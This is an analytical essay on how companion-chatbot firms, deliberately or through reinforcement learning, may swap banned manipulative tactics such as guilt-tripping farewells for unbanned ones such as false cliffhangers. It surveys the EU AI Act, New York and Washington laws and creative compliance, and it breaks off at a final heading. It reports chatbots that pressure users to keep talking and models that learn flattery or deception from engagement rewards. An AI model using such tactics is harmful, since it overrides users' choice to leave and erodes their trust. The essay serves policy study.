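# Deliberate and unplanned substitution around bans on AI manipulation

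## What does it mean to substitute around a ban on manipulation?

Companion chatbots are conversational programs that companies offer as friends, partners or confidants. These companies mostly earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they gain when users stay longer. Some companion chatbots keep users talking with tactics that many people would call manipulative, such as pleading with someone who has just said goodbye. Lawmakers have begun to forbid such tactics, often by listing them individually. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" toward minors. It gives eight examples, including simulated guilt or loneliness when a user wants to end a conversation.

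A ban on a manipulative tactic leaves the reason for using it in place. If a company still profits from long conversations, its chatbot may end up keeping people talking in some other way that nobody thought to forbid. A *listed tactic* is a way of influencing users that a law, a company rule or a training penalty names and forbids. *Unlisted influence* serves the same end and harms users in a similar way, but is not on the list. *Substitution* is a rise in unlisted influence caused by suppressing listed tactics.

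It can come about by two routes. On the *deliberate route*, or developer-side substitution, people at the developer know the list and design around it. On the *training route*, or gradient-side substitution, training reinforces whatever unlisted influence scores well, and no one plans it. (The gradient is the quantity from which a training program works out how to adjust a model.)

### Manipulation and ordinary persuasion

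Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main proposals into influence that bypasses reason, influence by trickery and influence by pressure. Each fits some familiar cases and misses others. People commonly count guilt trips as manipulation, even though the target usually knows exactly what the other person wants. This is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Nagging and peer pressure raise a similar problem for the trickery account, since they need not mislead anyone.

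Researchers at Google DeepMind draw a more practical line in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They describe rational persuasion as offering facts, reasons and evidence that a person can weigh and reject. Manipulation, as they define it, circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Their definition also requires manipulation to be deliberate, which suits a scheming salesman but applies poorly to a chatbot if nobody planned its behaviour.

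The philosopher Michael Klenk drops that requirement in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), which defines manipulation as purposeful influence whose means are not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the target. The purpose can be a function of the design and need not be anyone's intention. For example, a subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of locking customers in, whatever its designers were thinking. A working definition that covers both routes is that manipulation is influence directed at an outcome, by means that prevail because they work and not because they show the person reasons.

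The definition is broad, and Klenk concedes that it risks classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative. A chatbot's cheerful tone might qualify. Requiring harm narrows the definition. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, where something undermined the person's deliberation, from outcome harm, where the person ended up worse off. A chatbot that keeps a tired user talking past midnight can cause both.

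### Why rule-makers write lists

If a rule only forbade manipulation, regulators would have to argue over the definition in every case. A list of forbidden practices avoids much of that. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) has such a list in an annex, which legislators justified by the need for "greater legal certainty". Authorities may treat only the listed practices as unfair without a case-by-case assessment. The directive also has a *general clause*, a rule that forbids a kind of conduct by its nature or effect. This clause also covers practices that nobody listed, but authorities must assess each case to apply it. The annex has the drawback that legislators can change it only by revising the directive.

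The European Commission evidently still thinks the bargain is worthwhile. In November 2026 it proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the new annex contains 52 practices that are unfair in all cases. The proposal also has specific rules on matters such as addictive design. The National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that an authority enforcing those rules would not need to show that a practice was likely to distort the average consumer's decision, a burden that has made enforcement slow and uncertain.

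Software can apply a list too. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable habits in AI assistants, includes instructions for an evaluator that looks for "engagement hooks" in a conversation. Its checklist includes guilt language ("I thought you forgot about me") and cliffhangers, which are hints at something interesting that the assistant could have given at once. A developer could turn either item into an automatic check. But although both are listed as engagement hooks because they serve the same purpose, a rule that covered only guilt language would still allow cliffhangers.

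Clarity is a matter of degree. A policy analyst quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* described several of the dozen categories in New York's new law as broadly worded or undefined.

### Training and testing a chatbot

The training route depends on how developers shape a chatbot's behaviour. They start with a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing and adjust it in stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong, describes the stage that matters here, reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a prompt and has it write responses. The training program rates each response, then makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, so over many rounds the model's habits come to follow the ratings.

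The *reward signal* is the score that a model is trained to raise. It may come from users' thumbs-up ratings, from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from several sources together. A *penalty* is an amount that the training program subtracts from the reward when it classifies a response as using a listed tactic. Developers choose the signal, but no one has to decide which tactics the model should use, because training reinforces whichever ones raise the score. At OpenAI, a new signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to a model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger in ways the company had not intended.

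Developers also compare finished versions on real users through *A/B tests*, in which random groups get different versions of a product and the company measures how each group behaves. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between large groups was probably caused by the product. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a launch and looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. An A/B test can show that people stayed longer with version B, but usage figures don't show whether they were glad to have stayed.

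### Two firms and one line

Suppose that a law forbids companion chatbots to make users feel guilty for leaving, and forbids nothing else. (It is narrower than Washington's act. There the list opens with the word "including" and has an entry for statements designed to discourage taking breaks, so a cliffhanger might well fall under it.)

At firm A, a designer reads the law and removes the guilt lines. She still has a target for session length, the time a user spends in one conversation. So she instructs the chatbot to answer a user's goodbye with "I was about to tell you something." An A/B test shows that users stay, and the firm releases the change.

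At firm B, nobody writes any such line. Its engineers train the model with session length as the reward, and before the ban the model answered many farewells with guilt, which scored well enough. To comply with the law, the engineers add a penalty for guilt. During training, the model still produces varied replies to farewells. Some are plain goodbyes, which score low because the user leaves. Some still use guilt, but the penalty cancels their advantage. A few happen to be cliffhangers, which keep users in the session and draw no penalty. Each round of training makes cliffhangers more likely, until the chatbot regularly answers a goodbye with "I was about to tell you something."

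Users of the two apps read identical words at the same moment.

Firm B's result does not require the model to scheme. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that language models train on human text that contains a lot of manipulation, and that optimising a model for approval, clicks or watch time can then favour manipulation. They say a model has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. They add that an incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because training may be too short or may settle on another behaviour that scores fairly well.

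There is also a reason to choose a cliffhanger, which kept people chatting longest in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). In the study, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The bot gave one of six replies, assigned at random, and participants could leave or go on chatting for up to ten more minutes. On average, they stayed 16 seconds after a plain goodbye, 42 seconds after a guilt line ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!") and 98 seconds after the cliffhanger ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). Among the participants who wrote back and whose conversations the researchers coded, about 4 percent reacted negatively to the cliffhanger, compared with 21 percent for the guilt line.

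The participants were paid and had a single short chat with an unfamiliar companion, so the figures may not apply to someone who has talked with the same companion for a year. Still, compared with a plain goodbye, the cliffhanger added about three times as much time as guilt did. That gives a designer reading test results a reason to choose it, and a training process that rewards session length could favor it too. A firm that replaced guilt with a cliffhanger at every farewell could comply with the law and keep its users longer than before.

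A chatbot's cliffhanger is harder to defend as harmless than one in a novel or television series, because the chatbot's user has just chosen to stop, while a viewer who wants the next episode has chosen a story. If the chatbot had something worth hearing, it could simply have said it. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that enjoyment explained why people stayed. Curiosity accounted for most of the cliffhanger's effect.

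### What does not count as substitution

Rewording a listed tactic plainly violates the ban. If firm A had replaced "Please don't leave, I need you" with "Go on, then, I'll just sit here by myself", the chatbot would still be making the user feel guilty, and the remedy would be to enforce the existing rule. How much counts as rewording depends on how broadly the list describes each tactic. Washington's entry covers simulated distress, loneliness, guilt and abandonment, so it would probably cover a sulking chatbot whatever phrases the chatbot used.

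Influence that predates the ban is not substitution either, and there was a good deal of it. De Freitas and colleagues also had an automated user chat briefly with five commercial companion apps and then say goodbye. The apps answered 374 of 1,000 farewells with at least one manipulative tactic. By the researchers' percentages, about 79 of those replies used guilt of the "emotional neglect" kind and about 58 used a fear of missing out, the category that includes cliffhangers. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, collected similar material from 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and describe chatbots that endlessly coaxed users into further conversation. A sample that small, recruited partly from people who had posted about their experiences, cannot show how common the behaviour is, but it does show that some products behaved this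 way before Washington's act took effect. Finding cliffhangers in an app in 2027 would therefore not be enough to show substitution.

Some firms respond to a ban by stopping the harm. In the same audit, a wellness app called Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 farewells, so a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. A legitimate redesign may still lengthen some conversations. A reminder such as "You asked me to remind you about your medication" also delays a goodbye, but it gives the user a reason she can weigh, and she asked for it.

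Substitution differs from all of these in that the unlisted influence would have been rarer without the ban. Comparing its frequency before and after the ban can mislead. Suppose users get a cliffhanger in reply to 6 percent of their farewells before a ban and 15 percent a year later. If the rate would have reached 12 percent anyway, because designers were discovering how well cliffhangers work, then the ban accounts for only three of the nine points. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, cliffhangers held users much better than guilt did, so they might have displaced it without any law. One way to estimate the rate without a ban is to look at users the ban does not cover, such as adults under a law that protects minors, but this fails if the firm gives everyone the same version.

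To detect substitution, an inspector needs the number of cliffhangers per farewell rather than their share of manipulative replies. If guilt lines vanish and nothing else changes, that share rises even though users see no more cliffhangers than before. Substitution can also be partial. A ban that eliminates a hundred guilt lines but leads to thirty more cliffhangers may still leave users better off.

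The test treats firms A and B alike because the ban produced the cliffhanger at both. But the change may be driven by a designer's judgement about the law and her target at firm A, and by a scoring rule at firm B. It may leave instructions and perhaps emails about the law at firm A, but little more than training records at firm B. The threat of a fine could make firm A's designer reconsider, but at firm B it would change nothing until somebody noticed the cliffhangers and altered the reward.

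## What do current bans prohibit, and do they require intent?

Firms A and B showed their users the same words, but a person chose them only at firm A. Whether this difference matters legally depends on how a ban treats intent. A ban that applies only to people who meant to manipulate does not cover firm B, even if its chatbot keeps many users awake.

The American ban on spoofing in futures markets requires intent. A spoofer places a large order so that other traders expect the price to move, then cancels it before anyone can accept. When Congress outlawed the practice in 2010, it defined spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel". Congress had good reason to mention intent, since honest traders often cancel orders that look much like a spoofer's. But this means prosecutors must prove what a trader intended. The first criminal case ended in 2015 with the conviction of Michael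 Coscia, a trader who had used automated programs. The programmer who wrote them testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy. An engineer at firm A could give similar evidence about the cliffhanger, but nobody at firm B could, because nobody there asked for one.

Lawmakers have mostly avoided requiring intent in their rules on AI manipulation. But a company in firm B's position could use wording in both the European Union's AI Act and New York's new law to argue that intent, or at least design, still matters.

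### The EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and protects users of any age. It prohibits companies from marketing or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an authority must establish all of these conditions, along with a plausible causal link from the technique to the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice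 can give an authoritative interpretation.

The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, while "or the effect" seems not to. One way to reconcile them is to require that a company chose a manipulative technique on purpose, but not that it intended the resulting distortion. On that reading, the ban could cover firm A's cliffhanger but not firm B's.

The Commission reads the article differently. It says purposefully manipulative techniques are those that are designed to undermine people's autonomy or that "objectively aim" to influence them in that way. The purpose belongs to the technique, much as Klenk locates the purpose of a confusing cancellation page in its function. The Commission says explicitly that the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. Its examples are a system that learns manipulation from its training data, for which it cites the paper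 by Carroll and colleagues, and one that learns to game human feedback through manipulation. In the Commission's view, the objective can be the system's own, because the Act defines AI systems to include those with implicit objectives that nobody programmed.

A company could still contest this. Recital 29 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, removes the need to show that a provider intended to cause significant harm. That is a narrower point than the Commission's, since a company can intend to influence people without intending to hurt them. The same recital cautions against assuming "an intention to distort behaviour" where the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider could neither control nor foresee, which suggests that the drafters ordinarily expected some intention. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because they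 carry the Act's highest fines. Even so, the words "or the effect" strongly support the Commission's reading, because legislators would have had little reason to add them if the ban reached only companies that meant to distort behaviour.

The argument about "purposefully" might make no difference to Firm B, because the Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category and does not apply the word to them. If a chatbot says "I was about to tell you something" when it has nothing to tell, the statement is false, and the Commission notes that reinforcement learning can produce deception that no one intended. If the users are children, Article 5(1)(b) could also apply. It forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and its text contains neither "purposefully" nor the condition about impaired decisions.

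The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", if the company took appropriate measures to prevent and mitigate any significant harm that was reasonably likely. It makes a similar allowance for a chatbot that sometimes invents facts, if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. Firm B would have trouble using the exception because its chatbot used cliffhangers regularly and the firm's only safeguard was a penalty for guilt.

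### How much harm is enough?

Both firms would do better to argue that a cliffhanger does too little harm. The Commission's criteria for significant harm include its severity, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and how lasting or reversible the effects are. Brief, reversible effects may not count as significant unless they occur often. If cliffhangers kept users on a commercial app for the extra 80 seconds or so that De Freitas and colleagues measured, someone who said goodbye five times a day would lose roughly seven minutes, which an authority would struggle to call significant harm to an adult.

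An authority would have a stronger case if the farewells were part of something larger. One of the European Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like use and potentially causes harms such as suicidal behaviour. The guidelines also link addictive design to anxiety, depression and insomnia, and the recital includes harms that build up over time. An authority can act before anyone is hurt, but it must find the harm reasonably likely. It must also consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what the company did to prevent it. A case about farewells would be difficult because a dependent user has usually encountered many features of the app, and it is hard to tell what the cliffhangers contributed.

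The harm threshold could therefore protect firm A's planned cliffhanger as well as firm B's learned one. Like the intent requirement in the spoofing law, it helps keep the ban from covering ordinary conduct that merely resembles what the ban targets. But it also excludes a lot of deliberate manipulation whose effect on each person is small.

A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026), so a companion-app start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000. National authorities do most of the supervising, but the Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility for certain systems, including those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model.

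Enforcement has barely begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. They concerned the safety and security of general-purpose models, copyright and summaries of training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. No decision under Article 5(1)(a) appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the Commission's view of unintended manipulation remains untested.

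The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These have applied since 2 December. Article 5 itself now covers unplanned output of this kind. A provider breaches the new bans if such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. These safeguards must reflect the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The preamble mentions cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

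If legislators had written the same test into the ban on manipulation, firm B could hardly have defended itself by arguing about its purpose. An inspector could reproduce its cliffhangers by saying goodbye to the chatbot a few dozen times. The cliffhangers were arguably foreseeable too, at least after researchers published an experiment in which they worked better than guilt. Companies will soon have more guidance on how the test works for images. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

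### New York's twelve features

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no general harm threshold. It forbids operators from providing "unsafe AI companion features" to minors. It applies to most chatbots, not only companions, because it covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. The final print of the bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve categories of unsafe features. A law firm's summary of the signed act, The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), describes the same twelve.

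Several categories concern what the chatbot makes itself out to be. It may not suggest that it is human, alive or capable of human emotions, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user or authority over them. It may not present output as its own opinions or make emotional appeals, and it may not deceive minors about its mechanical nature. Other categories deal with how it treats the user:

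- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions
- use of health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
- encouragement to keep secrets, withdraw from other people or avoid professional help

The list also bars sexually explicit material, content that promotes suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse, and output that optimises engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails. The attorney general can add, by regulation, any other design feature that simulates companionship or a relationship, or that is deceptive to minors.

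A line such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" falls under at least two categories, since it expresses a human emotion and makes an emotional appeal. A cliffhanger doesn't clearly fit any of them. It appeals to curiosity, which is probably not what legislators meant by an emotional appeal, and it prolongs the session without necessarily overriding any guardrail. Firm A and firm B could therefore both replace guilt with cliffhangers and have a fair argument that they comply with the law on the day it takes effect. The attorney general could then add cliffhangers to the list as deceptive, at least where the chatbot has nothing to tell. This is quicker than amending a statute, but somebody has to notice the tactic first. The attorney general could not add a tactic that neither deceived minors nor simulated a relationship.

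### Is a learned habit a "design feature"?

For listed tactics, the main uncertainty about firm B comes from the act's definition of unsafe features as "design features" that generate the outputs in question at any point during an interaction. A company whose model had picked up flattery partly from user ratings, as OpenAI's seems to have done, could argue that a habit acquired in training is not a design feature. On this reading, "design" covers what a company builds into its product, such as a memory of earlier sessions, but not whatever else the model has learned to say. If legislators had wanted to ban every instance of an output, they could have done so without mentioning design.

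But if learned habits didn't count, the category for flattery and sycophancy would cover little of the problem it was presumably written to address, because few companies write an instruction to flatter. Most of the other definitions also describe what the chatbot produces, with no reference to anyone's plans. And a company designs the process that produces the habit, since it chooses the reward signal, decides what to penalise and releases the result. A court could therefore treat the trained model itself as the design feature. The broader reading, which includes learned habits, looks stronger, though no court has yet considered the question.

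The act refers to people's states of mind in two places, but neither concerns the choice of tactic. First, it protects a "covered minor", meaning someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. The Legal 500 suggests that an operator with a compliant method of checking ages may therefore have a defence if a child gets past it. Second, a court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their corporate structure to "purposely and unreasonably" limit or avoid liability, and this would frustrate recovery. Legislators therefore foresaw that a company might plan to get around the act, but they wrote no equivalent provision for a company that redesigns its chatbot to avoid the listed tactics.

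The attorney general enforces the act and can ask a court for damages, repayment of profits, an order to stop and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The act does not specify how to count violations. If each offending message is a violation, a thousand messages could cost an operator $25 million. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, but this remedy may not reach a model that learned to flatter from lawfully collected data. An order to stop would cover that model, and firm B could obey only by retraining it or filtering its replies.

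### The objection that the terms are too broad

Industry groups object more to the act's wording than to its lack of an intent requirement. *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Tech:NYC, which represents Meta and other chatbot operators, thinks the language is vague enough to raise First Amendment problems. The group also warns that companies may have to cut minors off from tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* points out that the act doesn't define flattery, sycophancy, personal opinions or emotional appeals. Justine Gluck, an analyst quoted by Boston 25 News, asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends".

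These complaints are fair. A tutor that tells a pupil "I think your second paragraph is the stronger one" has arguably offered a personal opinion, and one that adds "well done, that was hard" may be close to flattery. The act exempts chatbots that provide only research or technical assistance and cannot respond on other topics. A chatbot limited to algebra might qualify, but the general-purpose assistants that many teenagers use for homework would not. Courts would have to decide whether the vagueness makes the act unconstitutional, and they might uphold it by interpreting it narrowly.

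The broad wording still serves a purpose, because a ban on "emotional appeals" leaves much less room for substitution than a ban on telling users that the chatbot will be lonely. More precise terms would make it clearer to operators what they may do, but would also help designers who want to get around the ban.

### Other states

Other state laws put less weight on particular tactics, and some don't address them. Washington's act requires only reasonable measures, so an operator that took sensible precautions and still missed something would have a defence. An earlier New York law, in force since November 2025, doesn't restrict tactics. According to the New York Governor's Office's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, it requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Firms A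 and B could send these reminders and still use their cliffhangers. Under California's September 2026 law, according to Boston 25 News, chatbot developers must work out how their products could harm children, document what they did to prevent it and let an outside auditor check their work. Under a rule like that, how a cliffhanger arose would matter less than whether the developer had looked for it.

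### Developers' own rules

Some developers' rules about manipulation for their models tend to describe a kind of influence instead of listing tactics. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone is engaging. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to steer users toward an agenda of their own and includes psychological manipulation as an example. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on interactions that may lead to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

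Rules of this kind would cover a cliffhanger even if they didn't list it. They could also obstruct firm A if it rented its model from such a developer. Anthropic allows companies that build on Claude to customise and restrict it, but not to use it against the users it is serving, for instance by creating false urgency. A model that followed this rule would refuse the designer's instruction to keep people from leaving by pretending to have a secret to share.

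The text alone changes very little for firm B. If a company publishes a rule against manipulation but still rewards session length, the reward will shape the model's behavior unless the company also builds the rule into training. Users and regulators generally cannot fine a developer for departing from its own guidelines, although consumer law may apply if the company misled customers about them.

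### Judging conduct when nobody intended it

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make a general case for dropping intent requirements in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Their premise is that AI programs have no intentions. Many legal rules, such as those against fraud, require some mental state, so they will not cover harm that a program does without being directed to. A company could then reduce its legal exposure by replacing an employee with a program. If a salesman lies to customers, he and his employer may be liable, but if a chatbot learns to tell the same lie because it is rewarded for it, perhaps nobody had the required state of mind. Ayres and Balkin think people should not get a lighter duty of care by using a program in place of a person.

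They propose using objective standards, which the law already applies to people in many settings. A court can presume that someone intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, or it can compare their actions with what a reasonable person would have done. Responsibility falls on the people and companies that design and deploy the program, not on the program itself, much as it falls on an employer who sends out a risky agent.

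For firm B, the question would then be whether its engineers took reasonable care. They rewarded session length, knew that their chatbot had used guilt to lengthen sessions, and penalised only guilt. A careful engineer might have expected another tactic to replace it, and could have checked by reading a sample of farewells before release. A regulator could show all this from the training setup, without proving that anyone intended the chatbot to use cliffhangers. Firm A would do no better under this standard, since its designer foresaw the result.

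Some researchers would dispute the premise that AI systems lack intentions, because they define intention by behavior and think an AI system could meet that definition. The proposal still works if they are right, since a court can apply an objective standard to a company whether or not its chatbot has intentions.

A more serious worry is that intent requirements protect useful activity, especially speech. A chatbot produces a huge variety of sentences, and after any harm a jury may readily believe that the developer should have foreseen it. A cautious company might respond by removing warmth, humour and opinions from its chatbot, and Tech:NYC fears something similar in New York. The natural reply is that reasonable care requires only the precautions a sensible developer would take given their cost, not flawless output. Checking how a chatbot handles goodbyes costs little for a firm that already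 records the length of every session. This reply works well for cliffhangers, which researchers have described and measured, but it is weaker for a form of influence that nobody has identified yet, because it is hard to say what precaution the developer should have taken.

An objective standard could also be unfair, because it could treat a designer who plotted to keep users and an engineer who overlooked a side effect as equally at fault. The law can avoid this by basing liability on the objective standard and the penalty partly on intent. The AI Act already requires authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they set a fine. If both firms' cliffhangers did enough harm to breach Article 5, firm A could expect the larger fine, other things being equal.

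## How do product teams substitute deliberately?

At firm A, one designer read the law, removed the guilt lines and wrote a cliffhanger. In a larger company, several people would share this work, and none of them would have to break a rule. Tax lawyers and accountants have long done something similar for their clients, which the socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet calls *creative compliance*.

### Creative compliance

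McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes four ways to respond to a tax bill. People can pay willingly, pay while complaining, or break the law by hiding their money. If they can afford good advisers, they can also rearrange their affairs to claim the tax does not apply to them. This last response is creative compliance, which satisfies the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. McBarnet developed the idea from interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, partly in joint research with Christopher Whelan on company accounts.

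One of the examples concerns national insurance, a contribution that British employers and employees pay on wages. Some financial firms began to pay part of their salaries in shares, which were exempt. The government then extended the contribution to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms switched to fine wine, which staff could sell immediately but which wasn't traded on one. This case didn't involve manipulation, but as at firm A, the new rule named one way to avoid the contribution and firms moved to another that served the same purpose.

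McBarnet thinks this is possible because precise legal definitions show people exactly what they have to avoid, and because some people treat the law as material to work on, asking "where does it say I can't do that?" A product team with this attitude would read New York's twelve categories as a specification. Another team might read the same list as evidence of what legislators think harms children, and drop cliffhangers too.

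Creative compliance also offers some protection if it fails. Someone who loses in court after arguing that a scheme was legal usually avoids the penalties and stigma of plain evasion. A company that replaced guilt appeals with cliffhangers could say that it had read the law carefully and removed every tactic on the banned list.

### From the list to a new design

At a companion-app company, a lawyer might start by comparing the product with the list and marking every feature it covers. Designers remove those features. The growth team keeps its target for session length, since nobody asked the lawyer about targets. Sessions get shorter, and the team looks for ways to lengthen them again. Someone suggests cliffhangers, and someone else suggests ending every reply with a question. The lawyer checks that neither is on the list. The team then runs A/B tests and releases whichever version brings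 the average back up.

This substitution is deliberate because people who knew the list chose the replacement, even though everyone involved could describe their own part innocently. The lawyer gave legal advice, and the analyst ran a test.

Companies can limit a design change to the people a law protects. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) followed a company that supplies websites with cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking. In August 2022 the company added a "Reject All" button for visitors protected by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Visitors from other countries still saw a banner without the button.

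Testing matters because many plausible design changes have no effect. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy rules, removing the refusal button from the first screen of a consent banner raises consent rates by 20 to 30 percentage points, but many wording changes have no significant effect. Designers would struggle to predict which changes work, but an A/B test can show them. ÖIAT's *Platform Compliance* (2024), an Austrian study of manipulative interface designs, or *dark patterns*, lists A/B testing, which had no equivalent in traditional shops, among the tools that helped these designs spread online.

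If legislators respond with a new definition, the process can start again. In the 1980s, British companies had to include the debts of their subsidiaries in their group accounts. The law counted a company as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half its equity or controlled who sat on its board. As McBarnet explains, a parent could hold exactly half the shares and appoint half the directors, but give its own directors twice as many votes. This let the parent control the company while keeping the debts out of its group accounts. In 1989, Parliament adopted a broader test based on actual control. Companies then set up joint ventures owned equally by two partners, and claimed that neither partner was in control.

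### Where the effort goes

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure well. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, if the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others, so the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage.

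Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by reducing the incentives for competing tasks. They did not study bans, but a fine for guilt lines encourages cliffhangers in the same way, even though legislators don't want this effect.

Suppose a team spends *x* hours on a listed tactic and *y* hours on an unlisted one. The gains are *G*(*x*) and *H*(*y*), and each extra hour adds less than the one before. The cost is *C*(*x* + *y*), and each extra hour costs more than the last, because the designers are busy. The team does best when one more hour on either tactic would bring in exactly what it costs:

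*G*′(*x*) = *H*′(*y*) = *C*′(*x* + *y*)

A fine lowers *G*′, so the team cuts *x*. Its designers are then less busy, so another hour of their time costs less, and *y* rises until the two sides are equal again. The rise in *y* is smaller than the fall in *x*, so the substitution of effort is partial. If the company could always hire more designers at the same wage, *C*′ would be constant and *y* would not rise.

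There is another reason for substitution in chatbots, which does not depend on designers being busy. A companion chatbot usually sends one reply to a goodbye, so removing a guilt line from that reply leaves room for a cliffhanger.

### The team's calculation

A product team can keep the listed tactic, replace it with an unlisted one, or use neither. The listed tactic is worth its gain minus the expected fine, which is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. The unlisted tactic is worth its gain minus its own expected fine and the cost of the redesign. The team substitutes if the unlisted tactic is worth more than the listed one and more than zero, the value of using neither.

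The figures below are invented. They could be in millions of euros a year, and the fine is 35 in every case.

| Option | Gain | Redesign cost | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt line (listed) | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 17.5 | −7.5 |
| Cliffhanger (unlisted) | 8 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| Cliffhanger, with closer scrutiny | 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 8.75 | −1.75 |

Before the ban, the team would have kept the guilt line because it brought in 10, while a cliffhanger would have brought in 7 after the redesign. Under the ban, the guilt line loses money, so the team switches to the cliffhanger and still earns 5.25. Cliffhangers break even when the chance of a fine for them is 0.2. If that chance rises to 0.25, they lose money too, and the team uses neither.

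In this example, weak enforcement of the list leads to violations rather than substitution. If regulators fined only one in ten teams that used the guilt line, the line would still be worth 6.5, and a team that cared only about money would break the law. Substitution becomes the better choice once the chance of a fine for guilt lines exceeds about 0.14. A regulator that enforces the list more strictly but looks at nothing else could therefore turn violations into substitution.

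Real teams do not know these probabilities, and they care about their reputation. Many companies would refuse to break a clear rule whatever the odds, but would feel free to do anything it does not ban. This makes substitution more likely than the calculation implies.

The table is based on the assumption that guilt works better than cliffhangers, but De Freitas and colleagues found the opposite. Even if cliffhangers work better, a ban on guilt lines can still prompt a team to switch to them, because the team had little reason to look for something better while its guilt lines worked well.

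Looking for new tactics takes work. Credit-card companies have to think hard to invent profitable hidden fees, as the American Economic Association (2016) noted when describing a theoretical paper by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2016). *Exploitative Innovation* compares a firm's incentive to improve its product with its incentive to find new hidden charges. The second incentive is often stronger if firms cannot return all their hidden profits to customers through lower visible prices, and it can be strong even if competitors are free to copy the idea. Researchers have already done and published some of the search for cliffhanger tactics.

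### The evidence from cookie banners

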